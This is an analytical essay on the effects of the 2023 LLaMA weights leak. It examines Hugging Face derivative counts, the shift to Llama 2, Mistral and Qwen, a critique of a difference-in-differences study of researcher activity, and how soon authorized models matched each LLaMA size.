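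The census also includes many tutorial exercises. Gao and Gao found some version of "my awesome eli5 clm", the sample name in a Hugging Face tutorial on training language models, in 108 model names. Download figures are one way to discount such uploads. GPT-2 led with 13.6 million downloads, followed by an instruction-tuned MPT with 3.05 million. The most popular LLaMA derivative, a 7B Vicuna, came fifth with 1.02 million, behind small versions of BLOOM and GPT-2.

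### What changed when Meta published Llama 2

Meta received more than 150,000 download requests in Llama 2's first week, or about 21,000 a day, according to Al-Dahle (2023), in *Community-driven AI innovation comes alive with Llama 2*. The first LLaMA drew roughly 700 a day. The difference exaggerates the growth in interest, because people who took the first LLaMA from the torrent or a repost never had to ask Meta for it. Llama 2 also came with a license that allowed most commercial uses, and Microsoft and Amazon offered it on their cloud services from the start. Still, many people evidently wanted a copy they were allowed to use, which the leak had not given them.

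Meta's *The Llama Ecosystem* (2023) reported that people had downloaded Llama-based models through Hugging Face more than 30 million times by 27 September, with over 10 million of those downloads in the previous 30 days. About a third of the downloads in seven months therefore came in the last month. A month later, the technology news site The Stack (2023) reported Meta as saying that September alone had 30 million downloads. Those 30 days and September overlap almost completely, so either one figure is wrong or they count different things. Neither source separates Llama 2 from the first LLaMA.

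Raw download figures are unreliable because software often fetches the same file repeatedly. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) cite vLLM, a program for running models, which downloads a tiny version of OPT whenever its automatic tests run. They counted at most one download per user per day.

The number of derivatives rose steeply too. At the end of 2024, Meta reported more than 85,000 Llama derivatives on Hugging Face, over five times as many as at the start of the year, which implies slightly fewer than 17,000 in January. It had reported more than 60,000 that summer. Meta did not say what it counted as a derivative. But if there were at most a couple of thousand in July 2023, the large majority of January's derivatives had appeared in the five and a half months after Llama 2's release.

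Telling the two generations apart requires labeling each model by its ancestor. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) includes a sample with such labels. The paper draws on models with 1 to 13 billion parameters from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that tested models from April 2023 to June 2024. It keeps the 1,000 with the most downloads in the 30 days before 1 February 2025, excluding any its software could not process, and adds 18 from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

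| Label | Models in the sample | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First LLaMA | 69 | 6.8% |
| Llama 2 | 223 | 21.9% |
| Llama 3 | 62 | 6.1% |
| LLaMA design, version unknown | 217 | 21.3% |
| Mistral | 232 | 22.8% |
| All others | 215 | 21.1% |

Llama 2 has about three times as many descendants here as its predecessor, but the labels are not very reliable. The first row counts models that used LLaMA's design, had no tag naming a later version and dated from before 18 July 2023. An OpenLLaMA derivative from June would therefore be in the first row, while a model made from the leaked weights in August could be among the 217. Those 217 may also include models that share LLaMA's design but none of its weights. If all 217 came from the first LLaMA, it would have 286 descendants, more than Llama 2, but that is very unlikely.

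The selection also underrepresents older models. Downloads in January 2025 reflect what people still wanted nearly two years after the leak, when most early chatbots had better replacements. The size limit excludes every model made from the two largest LLaMAs. The sample is therefore better evidence of which models people kept using than of how many they made in 2023.

The researchers had a better way to identify a model's parents than the one they used for these labels. They calculated the probability each model assigned to each of 10,000 passages of text, which produced a list of numbers that tends to be similar for models with a common ancestor. On their scale, a re-upload of Llama 3's 8B model was 0.003 away from the original, and its nine next-closest neighbours, mostly fine-tuned versions of it, were between 7 and 222 away. The nearest neighbour of CodeGemma, a Google model for writing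 code, was 1,655 away. Comparing the 217 unlabelled models with the first LLaMA in this way could show which came from Meta's original weights.

Researchers who study model family trees usually rely on what uploaders declare. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built trees from 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, using the tags in which uploaders name a model's parent. This works poorly for the first LLaMA because Meta had not published it on the site, so there was no official page to name. Licenses are not a reliable guide either. In about 15% of the 320,065 parent-and-child pairs in the study, the child had a different license from its parent. Most of these changes were to looser terms, sometimes in apparent breach of the parent's license.

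### Meta's share of new derivatives up to 2026

If the leak had tied developers to LLaMA, Meta's models should have kept a large share of new derivatives for years. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) has the longest record of that share. Lambert and Brand tracked about 1,500 prominent open models and used parent tags to count new derivatives of each. They excluded derivatives with five or fewer downloads and re-uploads in the formats people use to run models at home, so their figures contain fewer duplicates than a count of names.

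Their series starts in November 2023, eight months after the LLaMA leak. Meta's models accounted for 25% of new derivatives that month. Mistral's share peaked at 57% in December, three months after the company released its first model, Mistral 7B, with weights free for anyone to use.

Meta's share then recovered to a peak of 44% in August 2024, the month after it released Llama 3.1. Lambert and Brand attribute the popularity of Llama 3 to its permissive license and range of sizes. The LLaMA name and existing community may also have helped, but the peak came 17 months after the leak and followed an authorized release.

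Alibaba's Qwen models were the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% by February 2026, when Meta's share was down to 11%. Meta's smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer Llama derivatives, because the total kept growing. Qwen also overtook Llama in total downloads in September 2025 and had nearly twice as many by March 2026. Lambert and Brand's May 2026 list of the most downloaded models of each size still includes three Llama 2 models but none from the first generation. That is partly because people got the first LLaMA from scattered reposts and a torrent, so no single page recorded all its downloads.

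These shifts are hard to reconcile with lasting lock-in, where an early choice becomes so difficult to reverse that people keep to it even after better options appear. Fine-tuning a different model mostly means running the same program on a different file. A developer with a good set of training examples for LLaMA could reuse them to fine-tune Mistral in a day or so.

In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) nevertheless conclude that open model development is strongly path-dependent, meaning that early choices shape later ones. They built a network of 685,139 models from Hugging Face records and scored those that had both a parent and children. For the 90 days after a model's release, let *X* be the number of new models derived from the model but not its parent, *Z* the number derived from the parent but not the model, and *Y* the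 number derived from both. The score is (*X* − *Z*) / (*X* + *Y* + *Z*), which runs from −1, when everyone keeps using the parent, to 1, when everyone switches to the new model. If *X* is 3, *Y* is 1 and *Z* is 2, the score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

The average score over 29,286 models was −0.53, and the most common score was close to −1. But a popular model's direct derivatives almost always score low. For example, a fine-tuned Llama 3 might attract five derivatives in its first 90 days, more than most models ever get. If 500 other people fine-tune Llama 3 directly, the fine-tuned model still scores −495/505, or −0.98. The average is therefore low mostly because a few base models attract most of the work.

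The score also cannot detect a move from LLaMA to Qwen. Wei and colleagues had to exclude base models, which have no parents, and they note that even successive versions of one family, such as Qwen 2 and Qwen 3, often have no recorded link. Their result covers only what happens within a family, where developers usually go back to the original base model and seldom build on someone else's derivative. Lambert and Brand's figures show developers leaving whole families within months. Together, the two findings suggest that developers did not stay with the leaked models for long. They are also evidence against the idea that the leak's effect compounded through long chains of models, each built on the last, although most of the models in the network date from long after 2023.

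Developers kept using LLaMA's design after they stopped using its weights. In the sample of 1,018 models, 587 listed "llama" as the design in their settings files, apparently including some of DeepSeek's own models, which the company trained from scratch. Using the design made sense because tools such as llama.cpp already supported it. Other companies could have copied the design from Meta's paper and code without the leak, but the leak may have contributed indirectly by bringing in the users who made those tools worth maintaining.

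### Why a large count does not show acceleration

A count of derivatives includes models that would have existed in some form without the leak. Suppose people made 1,000 models from the leaked weights by July 2023. Without the leak, the makers of 600 would have fine-tuned Pythia or GPT-J instead, and the makers of the other 400 would have waited for Llama 2. The leak then raised the July total by 400, and even that difference would disappear once those 400 models had been made from Llama 2. The other 600 may have been better because they were based on LLaMA, but a count would not show that. Nobody knows the real proportions, and the Hugging Face records can't be used to work them out.

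The gap between two counts is also a poor guide to the time saved. If a leak makes every model in a family appear 137 days earlier, the number of extra models on any given date is roughly 137 times the daily rate of new uploads. At one upload a day the gap is 137 models, and at 50 a day it is 6,850, although the time saved is the same. Laufer and colleagues found that the ten largest families on Hugging Face grew along S-shaped curves, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. The gap would therefore grow in the middle of a family's life and shrink towards the end, even if the time saved stayed at 137 days.

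Model-making was already spreading beyond large companies before LLaMA. Longpre and colleagues, who had Hugging Face's download records from June 2020 to August 2025, date this spread to late 2022 and credit Stable Diffusion. Image models of that type went from less than 1% of downloads to 20% within a year. Companies' models accounted for 69% of downloads up to the end of 2022 and 45% in 2023, and individual users' models made up much of the difference. Text generators' share fell from 21% to 11% over the same period because image models were growing so fast. The year LLaMA leaked therefore saw a large shift towards amateur development, but much of it was in image models.

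Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that governments should make leading AI companies publish a small version of each of their most advanced models. They present what followed LLaMA's release as "a natural experiment" in this kind of openness. Their evidence is about 15,800 citations of the original paper, 58,000 GitHub stars (a form of bookmark) for Meta's code, more than 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version, and over 60 studies that used LLaMA derivatives in safety research.

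These numbers show that LLaMA was extremely popular, but Upadhyay and colleagues do not estimate how many citations, downloads or safety studies there would have been if Meta had kept the weights to itself, or if researchers had used Pythia instead. The citations are especially weak evidence, since anyone could cite the paper without having the weights. Upadhyay and colleagues also report that openness did not reduce Meta's revenue from selling access to its models, but Meta had little such revenue to lose, because it did not sell access the way OpenAI did.

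Upadhyay and colleagues also treat 2023 to 2025 as one episode that began when Meta "released the LLaMA family of weights", and they do not mention the leak. But most hobbyists who used LLaMA in the first five months probably had leaked weights, while the later figures come largely from Llama 2 and its successors, which Meta published. Even a sound estimate of the whole episode's effect would therefore not separate the effect of the leak from that of Meta's later decision to publish. It would also be an imperfect test of their proposal, which calls for small models that learn from a company's larger private one. Meta trained each of the first LLaMA models directly on text.

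## A statistical study of research activity after LLaMA

Habibi (2025) estimated that LLaMA's release raised language-model researchers' activity by 40% to 140%. In "Open Sourcing GPTs", a chapter of *Essays in Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, he followed thousands of GitHub users through the first months of 2023 and compared those who worked on language models with those who didn't. The comparison was an attempt to estimate what would have happened without LLaMA, which counts of models, downloads and citations can't show because they have no comparison group.

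Habibi asked whether researchers had only switched from older open models to LLaMA or had done more research because of it. Switching would improve their models once, while more research could lead to further improvements and keep the technology advancing faster.

### Difference-in-differences

Habibi uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. Suppose language-model researchers averaged 10 contributions a week in January and 16 in April, a rise of 60%, while other programmers went from 20 to 24, a rise of 20%. The method assumes that the researchers' contributions would also have risen 20% without the event, and attributes the remaining 40 percentage points to the event.

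The method assumes that without the event, both groups would have changed at the same rate, even if they started at different levels. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption, and it can easily fail here. If excitement about ChatGPT would have raised the researchers' activity by 50% anyway, LLaMA's true effect in the example is 10 points, but the method still gives 40. Nobody can observe the researchers in a world without LLaMA to test the assumption directly, so the usual check is whether the two groups were moving together before the event.

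### Whom Habibi compared

Habibi identified about 6,400 language-model researchers from contributions to the GitHub repositories of language-model papers. His comparison group was about 4,800 people who had contributed to 20 large projects unrelated to AI. Each was the most popular project under its GitHub topic, excluding purely educational projects. He did not use other AI researchers for comparison because LLaMA probably affected them too. He also excluded Meta's employees and any researcher with no contributions before the release.

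The main measure was each person's weekly number of GitHub contributions, which include code changes, code reviews, pull requests and work on reported issues. The data covered 21 weeks, with at least 12 after the week of LLaMA's announcement and at most eight before it.

Habibi converted each person's weekly contribution count into a percentage change from their average before the event. If *b* is the earlier weekly average and *c* is that week's count, the measure is (*c* − *b*) / *b*. Going from four contributions a week to six therefore counts as a 50% increase, as does going from 40 to 60.

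Habibi used a language model to classify the researchers as academic or industry from their GitHub biographies, and he checked a sample by hand. Judging by the sample sizes, about 3,500 were academics and 1,600 worked in industry. The rest apparently gave no usable affiliation.

### The results

The table gives Habibi's main estimates, with 95% margins of error calculated from his standard errors.

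| Measure | All researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributions | +120% (±38) | +135% (±43) | +89% (±79) |
| All contributions, allowing each group its own trend | +134% (±47) | +145% (±53) | +113% (±128) |
| Code changes in public repositories | +37% (±26) | +43% (±28) | +27% (±39) |
| Extra contributions per person per week | +0.78 (±0.53) | +0.80 (±0.57) | +0.80 (±0.79) |

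The researchers' activity fell sharply in the week after Meta's announcement, then rose for five or six weeks before levelling off. Habibi suggests that they spent the first week trying out the new model instead of working on existing projects, and he left that week out of the estimates.

The 37% increase in public code changes is the most relevant figure for open development, because other people could use that code. The larger figure also includes reviews, issue discussions and, for users who chose to display it, work in private repositories. Some of the private work presumably became public later, when researchers published their papers.

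### Why the headline percentages may be too large

An average of individual percentage changes can differ greatly from the change in the group's total. Suppose one researcher made 8 contributions before the event and 24 in an equally long period afterwards, while another went from 24 to 8. Their combined output stayed the same, but the first researcher's rose by 200% and the second's fell by 67%, so the average is a rise of 67%. People with very little earlier activity can push the average up even more. Someone who went from one contribution in eight weeks to one every week would show a 700% increase.

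The control group has the same problem, so subtracting its change removes the distortion if both groups' work is equally irregular. It may not be, since researchers often write code in bursts around papers. Comparing the groups before the event would not reveal the problem, because each person's average change in that period is zero by construction. The slow build-up after the event doesn't rule out the problem either, since people may come out of a quiet spell gradually.

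Habibi preferred percentages because raw counts give more weight to very active users, but he reported that the finding also held with raw counts. The raw counts do show a statistically significant increase, but an extra 0.78 contributions per person per week is hard to reconcile with a doubling of activity unless the researchers had been contributing very little.

Habibi also used Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, and obtained a figure of 1.133. His results table does not identify this as a coefficient or a ratio. A coefficient of 1.133 would mean that activity roughly tripled, since *e*^1.133 is about 3.1, while a ratio of 1.133 would mean a rise of 13%. Both readings fall outside the overall range of 40% to 140%, although he describes the result as in line with his main estimates.

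The figure of 1.133 is more likely a ratio, meaning a 13% increase, than a coefficient, which would mean a tripling. The estimate from raw counts is an extra 0.78 contributions a week. That is 13% of about six, a believable weekly average for people who program regularly. For 0.78 to be a tripling, the average would have to be 0.37 a week, or about one contribution every 19 days. The standard error of 0.026 also fits a ratio better. If 1.133 were a coefficient, it would be 43 times its standard error, while the estimate from raw counts is only about three times its own.

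A 13% rise over 12 weeks equals about 11 extra days of the group's usual work. This measures extra effort rather than lead time, and a single contribution can be anything from a corrected typo to an important new method. The size of the estimated increase also depends heavily on the choice of measure. The evidence that researchers became more active is fairly good, but the claim that their activity more than doubled is doubtful.

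### The release and the leak fall in the same estimate

Habibi dated the event to Meta's announcement on 24 February. The week he left out ended on 2 or 3 March, depending on whether the announcement day counts. The torrent appeared on 3 March, so the "after" period in the main estimates begins at almost the same time as the leak and does not show what researchers would have done with gated access alone.

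Activity fell in the week between the announcement and the leak and rose afterwards, but this is only weak evidence that researchers were waiting for the leak. People whom Meta approved that week would have needed time to download the files and start a project, so even without the leak, activity might have dipped and then risen as more approvals arrived.

The chapter describes the event as Meta "open-sourcing" LLaMA, which blurs the difference between gated access and public weights. Habibi also writes that Meta provided a fine-tuned assistant along with the base model, which was true of Llama 2 but not of the first LLaMA. These descriptions don't change the estimates, but they make the study look more like a test of an authorized public release than it is. The study measures the combined effect of the LLaMA paper, the gated access and the leak, plus anything else that affected language-model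 researchers more than other programmers that spring.

### What else happened that spring

Habibi acknowledges that causal claims are difficult to make because so much was happening in language-model research. He also had no direct data on who used LLaMA. He tested several other explanations, with mixed success.

The two groups were already moving somewhat differently before the announcement. To account for this, Habibi first allowed each group its own straight-line trend. The estimate rose from 120% to 134%, when it should have fallen if a steady earlier rise among language-model researchers had produced the result. He then used synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the controls and earlier weeks that best match the researchers' past activity, and got similar results.

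These checks account well for a trend that simply continues, but poorly for interest that suddenly grows faster in March. Eight weeks is also a short period from which to predict the next 12. Those weeks came soon after ChatGPT's launch, when researchers may still have been finishing older projects before starting new ones on language models.

On 1 March, OpenAI released an API for the model behind ChatGPT, at a tenth of the price of the model that Stanford used to write Alpaca's training examples. The API gave researchers a cheap way to generate training data, compare models and build applications. It came out in the week that Habibi left out, so its effects would appear in the same weeks as LLaMA's, and his checks for simultaneous events do not cover it.

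The study period includes OpenAI's release of GPT-4 on 14 March. To exclude it, Habibi repeated the analysis with daily data from 30 days before LLaMA's announcement to 17 days after it. The increase was smaller but still statistically significant, which rules out GPT-4 as the sole explanation. However, the ChatGPT API was available for most of those 17 days, and so were the leaked weights, which appeared as a torrent about six days after the announcement.

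Habibi also found no significant jump in activity right after GPT-4's release. This is weaker evidence against a GPT-4 effect than it seems, because he attributes LLaMA's small early effect to the weeks it took to build up. If GPT-4 also took weeks to change what people did, the later, larger estimates would include its effect.

A rush to meet conference deadlines probably doesn't explain the increase. The ACL and ICML deadlines fell in late January, before LLaMA's announcement, and EMNLP's fell after the study ended. Only the NeurIPS deadline of 17 May fell in the weeks that Habibi counted as "after". Activity had levelled off well before that deadline and was about as high the week after it.

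The control group, programmers who maintain software unrelated to AI, is the weakest part of the design. Habibi argued that if LLaMA also made these programmers more active, his method would underestimate its effect, and their average activity did rise slightly. But the more serious risk is that the method overestimates the effect. These programmers had less reason to respond to ChatGPT, the API or GPT-4, so subtracting their change removes little of the general boom in language models. Other AI researchers would have shared more of that boom, but LLaMA would have affected them too, so no control group could have solved both problems.

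Choosing researchers by their papers may also bias the results. If the sample includes papers written after LLaMA appeared, some people counted as language-model researchers because they wrote code for those papers that spring, so their activity would rise almost by definition. Habibi also tried identifying relevant papers by searching titles and abstracts for "language model" and by grouping papers with similar text. Both methods gave similar results but still relied on contributors to paper repositories.

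### Academics, companies and the missing hobbyists

Academics could apply to Meta for the weights, so access through Meta would explain a larger increase in research activity among them at least as well as the leak would. However, academics still waiting for approval could have used the torrent.

Companies had less to gain from LLaMA because neither Meta's license nor the leak let them sell what they built on it. They also seem to care who controls the software they build on. Anyone could already use PyTorch, Meta's software library for building AI models, when Meta handed it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. According to the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy*, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found a notable increase in companies' contributions after the transfer, especially from chip makers. The code was no easier to get than before, so the change in control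 apparently mattered to them. The leaked LLaMA torrent came with no license, so it gave companies no similar reassurance.

Academics may also have responded more because they want models they can change. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (2025), a survey of about half a million papers, found that open-weight models made up 78% of the AI models scientists adopted. Scientists customised them in 40% of cases, compared with 18% for closed models. The survey covers many scientific fields and years since 2019, so it is only indirect evidence of why LLaMA appealed to universities.

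But the increase may not differ between academics and industry researchers. The gap between their main estimates is 46 percentage points, while the margin of error for industry alone is 79 points. In raw counts, both groups increased by about 0.80 contributions a week. The academics' percentage could be larger because they had contributed less before. Habibi found no statistically significant increase in public code changes by industry researchers, but the margin of error there is also wide enough to include the academics' figure.

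The people most likely to have depended on the leak are largely missing from the sample. A hobbyist who downloaded the torrent and improved a program for running LLaMA at home would count only if they had also contributed to a research paper's repository. This isn't a flaw for Habibi's question, which was about researchers, but his estimate could miss much of the leak's effect while also including too much of the wider boom, and these errors don't cancel in any predictable way.

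### A design that could isolate the leak

Later studies of AI and programming could make cleaner comparisons because, unlike the LLaMA leak, the events they used changed access for one group and not another. The changes were also later reversed. *Beyond Code* (2025) used Italy's temporary 2023 ban on ChatGPT to study the weekly activity of 88,022 GitHub users in Italy and two other countries. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) used a US export control order that cut off all customers' access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model, from June 2026 until 1 July. It compared people who had been using the model with people who never had, before, during and after the suspension.

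*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-source Innovation* (2024) faced a problem closer to Habibi's. It examined GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, by comparing programming languages that Copilot supported with ones that it did not. The analysis stops at ChatGPT's release, because ChatGPT helped programmers in every language and so affected the control group. Habibi could not avoid ChatGPT's influence this way, since LLaMA appeared three months after ChatGPT. But he could have used another of the Copilot study's methods, comparing software packages with themselves in earlier years. Following the same researchers through the spring of 2022 would have shown how much their activity normally rises at that time of year, though it would not have controlled for the boom of 2023.

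Meta's application records offer the best chance of isolating the leak's effect. Meta approved people on different dates, and some were still waiting when the torrent appeared on 3 March. If applicants needed Meta's approval, each person's activity on LLaMA projects should have risen soon after their approval date. If the leak replaced approval, activity should have risen soon after the leak among everyone still waiting, and changed little when Meta's approval arrived. The API and GPT-4 reached all applicants on the same dates, so they could not easily explain increases that followed individual approvals.

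A second test would look at applicants whom Meta rejected. Those who started on LLaMA in March probably used the leak, while those who started only after 18 July had probably been waiting for Llama 2. Some would never have started, and rejected applicants may differ from approved ones in skill or resources. The comparison among people still waiting is therefore fairer, particularly if Meta handled requests in order of arrival.

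This would require Meta to share its records and someone to match the applicants to GitHub accounts. It would also leave out hobbyists who never applied. Public code could fill part of that gap, because many programs fetched the weights from the unauthorized decapoda-research account by name. The date someone added that name to their code would show when they began relying on an unauthorized copy. Researchers could start with people who had worked on Stable Diffusion or GPT-J before February 2023, to avoid selecting people because they later used LLaMA.

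The time between a base model's release and each derivative's would be a more useful outcome than GitHub activity because it is already measured in days. *Racing to Release* (2026) calculated this delay on Hugging Face from records of more than 2.5 million models, keeping only derivatives that appeared within a year of their base model. Llama 2's derivatives could appear quickly because developers had already built the tools for the first LLaMA, so a simple comparison of the two models' delays would credit Llama 2 with some of the earlier work.

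Repeating Habibi's comparison for Llama 2 would be a useful check, but nobody seems to have done it. Llama 2 was an authorized public release, so a similar increase in activity would suggest that an authorized release can produce the same response as a leak. Björkegren used the dates of open and closed model releases, but to study investors' expectations. Long-term US bond yields rose by about 0.1 percentage points around the typical open release and fell by about as much around the typical closed one. Even if the releases caused those movements, they don't measure how much developers built.

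### Which companies release weights

Habibi also used 86 models with reported or estimated scores on the MMLU exam to examine what makes a developer more likely to publish a model. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best open alternative, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to publish it. For-profit developers were 14 to 18 percentage points less likely to publish than others. Among for-profit companies, however, Google, Meta and Microsoft were about 21 percentage points more likely to publish than the rest.

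He explains this with a mathematical model of a company that can either sell access or publish the weights and let outsiders improve them. A small company has few products that would benefit from the improvements, so it prefers to sell. A company that owned nearly all the possible uses would gain little from outsiders. The incentive to publish is strongest between these extremes, and even the largest technology companies own only a modest share of the possible uses for language models. The data on the 86 models can't show whether companies reason this way, and the link between quality and secrecy is only a correlation.

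The finding also complicates any study that uses authorized releases to measure the effect of openness. Companies decide what to publish partly based on which models are already available, and they can time a release for when interest is high. Activity may then rise after a release for the same reasons the company chose to publish.

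## How soon authorized models matched LLaMA

How long the people who used the leak would otherwise have waited depends on when somebody published a comparable model with permission. It can't be worked out from the model counts or Habibi's study. MosaicML released a model roughly equal to LLaMA-7B on 5 May 2023, 63 days after the torrent appeared. The largest LLaMA had no full substitute until Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July, 137 days after the leak. Meta never published a general-purpose Llama 2 to replace the 33B model.

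### What people could download before LLaMA

Dozens of open language models existed before March 2023, but Willison had found none that was easy to run on his own hardware, about as capable as GPT-3 and open enough to modify. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3, so it would have filled nearly 90 gigabytes even at 4 bits per parameter. Training it took 1.08 million GPU-hours, slightly more than LLaMA-65B, according to the LLaMA paper (Touvron and colleagues). *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) found that BLOOM stood out as weak even among older models, probably in part because its training text was heavily multilingual.

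GPT-NeoX-20B was a more practical size. The LLaMA paper lists its score on the MMLU exam as 33.6%, only 1.5 points below LLaMA-7B, but the two scores probably came from different test programs. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* later reported scores for both models from three programs. GPT-NeoX-20B got 33.3% on one and about 26%, barely better than guessing, on the other two. LLaMA-13B scored 47% on one of those two, the program Meta had adapted to test LLaMA, so its lead over GPT-NeoX-20B was about 21 points rather than the 13 implied by the LLaMA paper's figures.

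LLaMA-7B was a much smaller advance. openlm-research's *OpenLLaMA* reports that it averaged 0.53 on 21 measures of reasoning, reading and common sense, while GPT-J, which EleutherAI had released in 2021, averaged 0.51. At least on tests like these, people whose computers could hold only a 7B model gained less from the leak than people who could run the larger ones.

Flan-T5-XXL is an exception, a public model that beat LLaMA-13B on MMLU by eight points. It was trained to follow instructions on a collection of academic tasks called FLAN, which seems to improve test scores more than usefulness as an assistant. Almazrouei and colleagues fine-tuned Falcon-40B on several datasets and had 15 people rate the results on 250 prompts without knowing which version they were reading. The FLAN version did best on a standard set of language tests, but the raters liked it least. Flan-T5 would probably also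 have disappointed a hobbyist who wanted a chatbot.

### The authorized releases

| Model | Date (2023) | Sizes | License | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT | 28 March | 111M to 13B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| Pythia | April (paper) | 70M to 12B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| StableLM | April | 3B, 7B | CC BY-SA 4.0 | – |
| MPT-7B | 5 May | 7B | Apache 2.0 | 26.8 |
| Falcon | Late May | 7B, 40B | Apache 2.0, after a more restrictive first version | 26.2, 55.4 |
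| OpenLLaMA | Early May (7B preview) to June | 3B, 7B, 13B | Apache 2.0 | – |
| MPT-30B | June | 30B | Apache 2.0 | 46.9 |
| Llama 2 | 18 July | 7B, 13B, 70B | Meta's own | 45.3, 54.8, 68.9 |

The scores come from *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), which reports the better of Meta's own test result and any published result for MPT and Falcon. Meta did not test the models marked with a dash. All the licenses in the table allow commercial use. Meta's first license did not, and the leak gave no one that right. Falcon's first version came with commercial restrictions or royalties, according to *MPT*, an account of the period by the software company noze.

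The first three releases were not close substitutes for LLaMA. *Pythia* (2023) describes a set of models for studying how language models change during training, all trained on the same text in the same order. They were trained on only 300 billion tokens and StableLM on 800 billion, compared with a trillion for LLaMA-7B. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) offered seven model sizes, but Almazrouei and colleagues placed it and Pythia in a group that performed far below the leading models.

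Llama 2 kept most of LLaMA's design. Meta trained every size on two trillion tokens and doubled the context length to 4,096 tokens. It also reduced the memory the 70B model needs for long texts. A language model stores a set of numbers for each token it processes, which many parallel components called attention heads then use. Normally each head has its own set, but in the 70B model groups of heads share one.

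The longer training made the small models much better. Llama 2 7B took 184,320 GPU-hours to train, more than twice as many as LLaMA-7B, and scored 45.3% on MMLU, compared with 35.1% for LLaMA-7B. That was nearly as high as LLaMA-13B's score.

Meta also released chat versions. It first fine-tuned them on example conversations, then had people choose between pairs of answers. It trained a separate model to predict those choices and trained the chat models to give answers that this model scored highly. No hobbyist had trained a chatbot with human feedback on that scale.

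Llama 2's license let people use, modify and share the weights, including in commercial products, subject to a list of prohibited uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission, and nobody could use the model's output to improve a competing language model.

### How long each size of LLaMA stayed ahead

The table compares each LLaMA model with its most plausible replacements on the same tests from the Llama 2 paper. "Code" is the share of short programming tasks a model solved on its first attempt, and "Math" is its average score on two sets of math problems.

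| LLaMA | Replacement | Lead time | MMLU (%): LLaMA, replacement | Code (%): LLaMA, replacement | Math (%): LLaMA, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | MPT-7B | 63 days | 35.1, 26.8 | 14.1, 20.5 | 7.0, 4.9 |
| 7B | Llama 2 7B | 137 days | 35.1, 45.3 | 14.1, 16.8 | 7.0, 14.6 |
| 13B | Llama 2 13B | 137 days | 46.9, 54.8 | 18.9, 24.5 | 10.9, 28.7 |
| 33B | Falcon-40B | About 12 weeks | 57.8, 55.4 | 26.0, 15.2 | 21.4, 12.6 |
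| 33B | Llama 2 13B | 137 days | 57.8, 54.8 | 26.0, 24.5 | 21.4, 28.7 |
| 65B | Llama 2 70B | 137 days | 63.4, 68.9 | 30.7, 37.5 | 30.8, 35.2 |

Whether the lead in the 7B class was 63 or 137 days depends on the task. *Introducing MPT-7B*, MosaicML's original announcement, reports 12 tests, with MPT-7B and LLaMA-7B each coming first on six. MosaicML ran both models through the same program and did not tune the prompts to favour either. In Meta's results, which mostly agree, MPT-7B was better at code and within four points of LLaMA-7B on common sense, reading and mathematics, but it was five points behind on factual questions and close to chance on MMLU. It was a good enough substitute for somebody learning to fine-tune a model.

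MosaicML fine-tuned MPT-7B on some of the same data used for Vicuna and Alpaca. The resulting chat model was for non-commercial use only (MosaicML, 2023), although the base model had no such limit.

In the 13B class, the lead lasted between 108 and 137 days. The 13B OpenLLaMA was out by 19 June, according to The Decoder's *OpenLLaMA is a fully open-source LLM, now ready for business* (2023). A preview trained on 600 billion tokens averaged 0.56 on the 21 measures, slightly above LLaMA-7B, but openlm-research did not compare it with LLaMA-13B. The way it split text into tokens also made it unsuitable for writing code. In June, MPT-30B exactly matched LLaMA-13B's MMLU score, but it was more than twice as large.

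The 33B class is harder to judge because Meta trained a 34B Llama 2 but held it back. That model scored 62.6% on MMLU, nearly as high as LLaMA-65B. Touvron and colleagues explained in the Llama 2 paper that they had not had time to "red team" it sufficiently, meaning to have testers try to provoke harmful answers. This size mattered to hobbyists because LLaMA-33B took up about 17 gigabytes at 4 bits and fitted on a 24-gigabyte gaming card, while Llama 2 70B needed at least 35 gigabytes.

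Falcon-40B became a partial replacement in late May, close to LLaMA-33B on general knowledge but far behind it in code and mathematics. Llama 2 13B was a better one. It trailed LLaMA-33B by no more than about three points in any of Meta's eight test categories, beat it by seven in mathematics, and needed less than half the memory. So most owners of a 24-gigabyte card had a reasonable substitute 137 days after the leak, though anyone who wanted the best general model that would fit still had a reason to keep LLaMA-33B.

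### The dispute over Falcon-40B

For a few weeks in mid-2023, Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard incorrectly ranked Falcon-40B first among open models, above the larger LLaMA-65B. If the ranking had been right, LLaMA-65B's lead would have lasted only about 12 weeks.

The leaderboard's MMLU score for LLaMA-65B was 48.8%, nearly 15 points below the score in Meta's paper. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was among those who questioned the ranking, according to Analytics India Magazine. Another researcher, Yao Fu, ran his own test and got about 63% for LLaMA-65B and 49% for Falcon-40B, according to users in the Hugging Face discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results*.

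Hugging Face then compared three programs for measuring MMLU. All three gave the model the same questions with four possible answers, but they used different methods to identify the model's choice. The original program, by the Berkeley researchers who designed the exam, picked whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next token. Stanford's HELM program had the model write its most probable next token, and marked it wrong unless it was the correct letter. EleutherAI's program, which the leaderboard used, compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and words together.

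| Model | Original (%) | HELM (%) | EleutherAI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.6 | 63.7 | 48.8 |
| LLaMA-33B | 58.4 | 58.3 | 45.7 |
| Falcon-40B | 55.8 | 57.1 | 52.7 |
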